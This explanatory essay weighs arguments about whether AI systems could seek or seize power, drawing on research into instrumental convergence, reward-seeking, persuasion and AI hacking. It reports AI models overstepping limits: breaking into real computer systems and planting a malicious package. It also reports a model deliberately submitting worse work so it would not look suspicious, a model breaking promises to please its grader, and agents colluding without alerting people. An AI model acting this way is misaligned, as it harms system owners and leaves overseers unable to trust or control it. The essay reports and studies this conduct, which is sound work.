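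Mortality limits how long a human tyranny can last and how attractive it is. Stalin's rule ended with his death in 1953, but an AI that took control would not grow old.

Sympathy for people is the most important restraint on a superintelligence, because it can work even when the AI would be certain to succeed in seizing control. Fear of punishment and dependence on people weaken as an AI gets better at avoiding detection and managing without human help. Having wants that can be fully satisfied restrains an AI for longer, but may not be enough if seizing control carries almost no risk.

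### Do language models learn human values?

Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. Developers train these models to predict human writing, and writers mostly express values that their readers share. A model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a word like "wrong". It therefore learns values along with facts. Heylighen thinks that if someone asked such a model to plan a paperclip factory, the plan would never use human bodies as a raw material, because nothing in the model's training makes that a plausible next step.

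Heylighen also gives a deeper reason for LeCun's view that AI has no drive to dominate. Living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, and natural selection favoured those that competed hard for resources. An AI doesn't have to maintain itself, and people select AI systems for being useful. Heylighen thinks this makes them more likely to flatter their users than to overpower them. He accepts that an AI might act unethically to help a user, for example by blackmailing a boss who was about to dismiss that user, and he wants developers to train models to avoid this.

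Grace is hopeful for a similar reason. Some people fear that an AI with almost human values would still create a worthless future if those values lacked a single element, such as boredom. Grace replies that a face also looks badly wrong if a single part, such as the nose, is missing. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never do. If AI learns values as well as it has learned faces, it may not leave out anything so important.

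Stuart Russell imagined people telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it giving everyone tumours so that it could test treatments faster. In a small test, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

These arguments make it unlikely that a language model would misunderstand what people want as badly as the imaginary paperclip-maker does, but they don't show that it would act on what it understands. A con artist understands honesty and still deceives people. After a model learns to predict text, developers also train it by rewarding good results, and it may learn from this that some results matter more than the values it has read about.

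Heylighen also uses his point that no computer could evaluate every outcome to argue against instrumental convergence. He says an AI could never list everything that might get in the way of making paperclips, from earthquakes to termites. But an agent can recognize that resources are useful without foreseeing every obstacle, just as people save money for emergencies without listing every possible one.

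### How often would an AI want power?

The decision rule assumes that an agent consistently pursues its goals and takes any opportunity that looks good enough. Grace doubts that useful AI systems need to behave this way. She imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to make it tidier. Employers often prefer workers who follow rules predictably to workers who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways, and they may want the same from AI.

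Many goals are also too short-term to justify a takeover. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game gathering resources. Even for longer-term goals, seizing control is rarely the best method. Grace would like a good romance, and she admits that ruling the universe might help if it took no effort or resources. But it would take so much of both that the idea is laughable. She agrees that takeover would be easier for an AI than for her, but she asks whether it would be easy enough to be the best option.

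Grace gives good reasons to expect that most AI systems would not seek control over people. These reasons are less reassuring about systems that developers build to work on long projects with little supervision, because that work requires more than a fixed set of reflexes. Her argument that a takeover isn't worth attempting also depends on the chance of success, which rises with ability. So an attempt that would be absurd for Grace or today's AI might make sense for a superintelligence.

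Tarsney asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value, and that its goals are random, with no outcome more likely to be its favourite than any other. He then proves several results:

- If one option leaves open everything that a second option does, and more besides, the agent is more likely to choose the first.
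- If the first option also makes the agent better at bringing about whatever it might want, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. It will even run a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.
- When each option gives a power that the other lacks, it may be impossible to say which option the agent is more likely to choose.

The last result matters because most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with about 8% for each of the rest. The better option depends on what the agent wants:

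| The agent's goals | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good and one is bad | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome is good and nine are bad | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from disaster, while one that is hard to please wants help getting the one thing it likes. We can't predict both choices by assuming that agents pick whichever option gives more power, because no single sense of "more power" fits both.

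Near-absolute power is an exception, because it includes nearly every lesser power. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and is little help in predicting agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have strong rivals and seeking power is risky. This fits the decision rule and suggests that a superintelligence would be more predictable in this respect than a system of about human ability.

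Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Developers train systems towards particular goals, and an AI might also have an aversion to power itself. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. *The Veto Variable*, which defends instrumental convergence, concedes to another critic, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that knowing which way an agent's incentives point, without knowing how strong they are, is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

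Thorstad criticizes a mathematical argument that AI systems would resist being switched off. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between possible states of the world, some of which it finds rewarding. The agent can reach many states while it is running, but stays in a single state forever once it is switched off. Most ways of distributing the rewards among the states therefore put the best reward in a state the agent can reach only by staying on.

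In reply, Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most agents would choose to go there. Either developers could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or counting states is a poor guide to what real agents would do. The argument is good, but it applies only to proofs that count states. An AI that wanted to finish a task would still have a reason to stay on, because it couldn't finish the task in Dreamland.

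### What goals do trained models have?

Whether people will set an AI's goals, as LeCun claims, depends partly on training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often a computer program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

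Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, and others on documents describing the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task and had it promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. The copy could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

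| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, whether that was honest or not. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to regulators. The model's beliefs about the grader strongly affected the late version's behaviour but only slightly affected the early version's. The researchers also saw the tendency in trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.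 The increase was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others.

This is evidence against LeCun's assumption that developers simply set an AI's goals. OpenAI chose what to reward, and the model learned to act on its beliefs about rewards, even when it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted something else. However, the model had received no safety training and most of the tests involved coding, so the results don't show how the released version of o3 behaves in general. They also don't show that the tested model wanted power. A model that seeks a grader's approval may be easy to control while the grader is watching and judging well. Its behavior without a grader is harder to predict, and Højmark and colleagues warn that in an extreme case it might try to take over the grading.

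More recent models have done damage while pursuing the tasks people gave them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts to find a hidden piece of information and that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

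Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to put a malicious package into a public software library, but it needed an email address, and getting one required a phone number. It tried to get cryptocurrency to pay for a number, failed, and found a free email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

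The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although it had strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more willing to admit that it might cause harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to attack when the researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised.

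Anthropic describes this behaviour as reckless. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Better training may therefore help, although Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently outside a simulation.

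None of the models in these incidents showed a drive to dominate, which supports LeCun. But the incidents also support his critics, because Mythos 5 sought money, accounts and access to other people's computers to achieve an ordinary goal. In the Hugging Face attack, about two-thirds of the agents whose motives the investigators classified were after computing resources or login details, mainly to pass a test. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and the models' ability made it more harmful, since a less capable model with the same goal would not have got into the systems.

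The finding that the models hid nothing applies only to these four incidents. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. The assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted worse work because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

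## Could an AI gain power without people granting it access?

An AI could gain some power without anyone's permission by breaking into computers, and it could persuade people to give it more. So far, though, people have given AI systems most of their access because they found it useful to do so. Some critics find this reassuring, because a person's power comes largely from money, office, rights and allies, and an AI has only as much of these as people give it. How reassuring this is depends on how readily people grant access and whether they can take it back.

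### Does intelligence outweigh other advantages?

Grace accepts that intelligence helps in gaining power. But money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy help too, and an AI may start with none of them. The case for danger assumes that a lead in intelligence will eventually outweigh a lead in everything else. She knows of no reason to believe this, and notes that elephants don't rule gnats despite being much more intelligent.

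The gnat example is weak because elephants want nothing from gnats. People have a reason to fight mosquitoes, and they have helped rid many countries of malaria by draining marshes and spraying insecticide, but plenty of mosquitoes remain.

Grace also separates two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that whoever has more control now will have a larger share later. The other is that whoever is more intelligent will gain control even from a weaker starting position. Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems own 1%. The first claim favours people, and the AI systems catch up only if the second is true. If the AI systems' wealth grew by 20% a year and people's by 3%, the two would be equal after about 30 years. But this could happen only if the law let AI systems own property and keep what they earned.

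Sienicki and Sienicki name four things that can turn intelligence into practical influence: freedom to act without step-by-step direction, resources, authority to make decisions, and coordination with others. Changing any of these can change what a system can do without changing its intelligence. A model with access to a hospital's records can answer questions that it couldn't answer from its training alone. A fairly limited system can have a large effect if a power company puts it in charge of the grid.

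### The difficulty of getting people to cooperate

In his 2023 New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus argues that stories of AI takeover underestimate how hard it is to get people to do what one wants. He borrows "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to describe everything that gets in the way of a plan. In these stories, friction constantly hinders people but never the AI, even though the AI has no body and depends on people for everything physical.

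Vladimir Putin had an army, a spy service and dictatorial power when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. But he was badly wrong about whether Ukrainians would fight, because he planned the invasion with a small circle and his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus adds that American health authorities, despite their enormous expertise, failed to get the public to wear masks consistently during the Covid-19 pandemic. People also cheat the software that manages them, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they worked together to trick it into raising fares. If an AI tried to manipulate people, some of them would use their own AI tools to manipulate it in return.

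Elkus doesn't claim that this refutes the fear of AI takeover. His examples are good evidence that a plan involving millions of people will go wrong somewhere, but weaker evidence that the planner will do little harm, since Putin's miscalculation led to a long and deadly war. Finding a few helpers is also easier than making a whole population obey. If one person in 10,000 would help an AI in return for money, the AI could find about 100 helpers by asking a million people, but any of the other 999,900 could report it.

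### Access that people grant because it pays

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming agents. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Each step takes time, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

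Their account is a useful reminder that an AI can have ability without having power. A model that can diagnose an illness has no effect in a hospital that hasn't bought it. But Narayanan and Kapoor limit their forecast to a world with AI far more advanced than today's but without superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. They say they don't know what would come after that. Their account therefore applies more to AI of roughly human ability than to the systems that worry people most.

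Adoption can also be fast where AI is most useful. At Anthropic, for example, the amount of research that AI does independently has grown rapidly. AI companies are unusually eager to use AI, so they are a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or courts will adopt it. But a misaligned AI could do a lot of damage inside an AI company, for example by interfering with the training of the next model.

People who give an AI access rarely think of it as giving the AI power. Suppose an AI prepares a firm's payments and a manager approves them. After 500 payments without a mistake, the manager stops reading them closely. The firm then lets the AI make payments of up to $1,000 by itself, and later raises the limit. Nobody decides that an AI should control the firm's money. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that routine approval offers little protection if the reviewer lacks the time or knowledge to refuse,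 and that the limits in place when a firm first installs a system may not last.

Grace thinks distrust will slow this process. People can't see an AI's values, so they have reason to prefer a human employee or a simpler tool wherever trust matters. She adds that even an unpaid AI could gain a little influence through its work, for instance by writing advertisements that sell the product and also slightly further its own aims.

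### Could AI persuade people to grant it access?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

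The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

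The AI seems to have won because it wrote much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it for several hours. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

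In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on giving was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

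People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people while hiding its purpose. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

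The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.034). Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by 1 point after the hidden campaign, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance. Four in ten people in the hidden campaign never encountered its message, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even among those who did encounter it, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users of the altered chatbot also found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

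The experiments suggest that AI is very persuasive when someone chooses to discuss a subject with it, and much less so when it has to work its message into conversations about other things. Velez and colleagues may have underestimated what a determined company could do, because they changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be restrained. But they also chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, which may have made the effect larger.

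An AI that wanted more access would rarely need to change public opinion. It might only need to persuade one network administrator to share a password, and an administrator who works with the AI all day already has long conversations with it. It would also matter less that the effects of persuasion fade, because the AI could do damage with the password before the administrator had second thoughts. However, neither team asked anyone to break a rule or risk a job. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is very different from betraying an employer, so we can't infer from the experiments how often an AI could persuade someone to do that. An AI also has to reach the people it wants to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect online services to tighten their identity checks as AI improves.

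People might also give AI systems power openly. Grace imagines AI systems claiming, in moving terms, that they are a suffering and oppressed minority. If people believed them and granted them property or votes, AI systems would gain some of the advantages that critics say they lack.

### Could AI break into computers?

An AI that breaks into a computer doesn't need the owner's consent. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder tests, the hardest of which is a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into that network on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.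 According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the result doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. But the safeguards exist mainly to stop users from misusing the models, and they may do less to restrain a model pursuing its own goals. Claude models also did break into real companies' systems in the incidents that Anthropic assessed.

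These results are strong evidence against the claim that an AI has only the access people give it, but they don't show that an AI could turn a break-in into lasting power. Once a company notices an intruder, it can disconnect its machines, change its passwords and restore its files from backups. An AI would have to use its access before then, perhaps by stealing money to rent computers or hire people. Claude Mythos 5 failed to get cryptocurrency during one of those incidents, but the money was only for a minor expense, and a more capable model might do better.

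### Could AI help a small group seize power?

A group of people could use AI to seize power even if the AI had no harmful goals of its own and followed their instructions exactly. This would not be an AI takeover, because people would be in control. But it would remove a protection the critics rely on, which is a would-be dictator's need for help from many people who can refuse.

When South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law, his subordinates asked an intelligence official to locate people for possible arrest. An AI with access to phone records might have done this without involving the official. AI could also read intercepted messages, censor news reports and draft thousands of arrest warrants, work that would otherwise take a large staff, who might leak the plan. But Yoon would still have needed soldiers, or robots and armed drones that could replace them, to drag lawmakers out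 of the National Assembly.

The plotters wouldn't have to replace everyone. Suppose 100 officers command a country's forces, and the side most of them join will win. If machines that always obey the president take over 51 of their posts, the other 49 officers know the president will win. Many of them may then obey orders they would have resisted if they had expected their colleagues to resist too.

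AI could also make a coup harder. If a developer trained a model to refuse illegal orders, every copy would refuse, whereas human officers give in one at a time. But whoever controls the model's training could also remove that refusal from every copy, or train the model to secretly obey them. If an army relied on such a model, an important check on its leaders would depend on a few engineers and their superiors instead of thousands of soldiers.

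### Could people lose control without anyone seizing it?

People could also lose control through many decisions that each seemed sensible. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose meaningful influence over them, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. Handing over decisions does not cause a permanent loss of control as long as people can reverse it.

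A city might let an AI run its water supply because the AI wastes less water than human operators do. Over ten years, the operators retire and the city doesn't replace them. The council still has the legal right to switch the AI off, but nobody remembers how to run the system without it. The AI doesn't have to resist a shutdown, because the council can't order one without cutting off the city's water. The city could avoid this by keeping some trained staff and regularly practising a return to manual control, though that costs money and has no visible benefit in most years.

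Competition makes such precautions harder to keep up. A firm that has people check every decision may lose customers to a faster and cheaper rival that doesn't. If this happened across the economy, people might still own every company on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they wanted from those companies. People would also have less bargaining power, since governments and employers treat them well partly out of need for their taxes and work, and workers have no leverage in a strike if nobody needs their work.

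Optimists answer that people already live among organisations more capable than any individual. Large companies sometimes trick their customers, but most people are much better off than their stone age ancestors, who had more direct control over their surroundings. This is a fair reason to doubt that losing control always makes life worse. But companies have had to keep the support of enough customers, workers and voters to survive, and it is uncertain whether AI-run institutions would need to.

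A gradual loss of control could happen even if the critics' premise is true. The AI systems would have only the access that people had given them, and nobody would have had to trick or overpower anyone.

### Does the level of ability needed for takeover keep rising?

People who worry about AI have a general reply to arguments about its disadvantages, which is that developers will keep building more capable systems. They will do so because people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as curing every disease, and because people compete with each other. A political party whose rival uses AI to win votes, for example, will want a better AI. So even if an AI slightly more capable than people would fail to take over, they conclude, a later one will be capable enough.

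This reply works if the level of ability needed for a takeover stays the same, but that level can rise. As people gain experience with AI, they may get better at controlling it, and they can use some AI systems to guard against others. Similarly, a modern soldier could do far more damage to the Inca army than one of Pizarro's men could, but no soldier can take over even a small city alone today, because other people's weapons have improved too.

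The question is then which rises faster. Suppose an AI needs to be ten times as capable as today's systems to take over. With invented growth rates, the time until it can do so is as follows:

| AI's ability each year | Level needed for takeover each year | Years until AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Stays the same | 3.3 |
| Doubles | Rises by 50% | 8 |
| Doubles | Rises by 90% | 45 |
| Doubles | Doubles | Never |
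| Quadruples | Rises by 50% | 2.3 |

Nobody can measure either quantity like this. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them, and stress that neither has an agreed scale. The table still shows why the "eventually" argument is too hasty, and that better defences are not enough if AI improves much faster than they do.

The race has already begun in computer security. AI first beat a small, weakly defended test network, and about eight months later it beat one with much stronger security. Many organisations take longer than that to replace an old computer system. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses,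 but this helps only if they do it before attackers exploit them.

Grace expects people with good AI tools to keep up with independent AI systems better when there is time to use the tools. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic has an advantage in a shop, but not when buying a house, because anyone can take out a calculator for a decision that large. Likewise, people with AI tools may match an independent AI at planning a research programme over several months, but they are more likely to fall behind in a five-hour cyberattack unless they let their own AI respond without waiting for them.

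If AI systems do much of the defending, it matters whether they would side with other AI systems. Working together secretly is hard, and systems with different goals might gain more by serving people than by joining a plot. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated across two different models, and investigators found none that tried to alert a person. If the AI systems guarding a network behaved the same way, adding more of them could make a takeover easier, because an intruder would have more allies inside.
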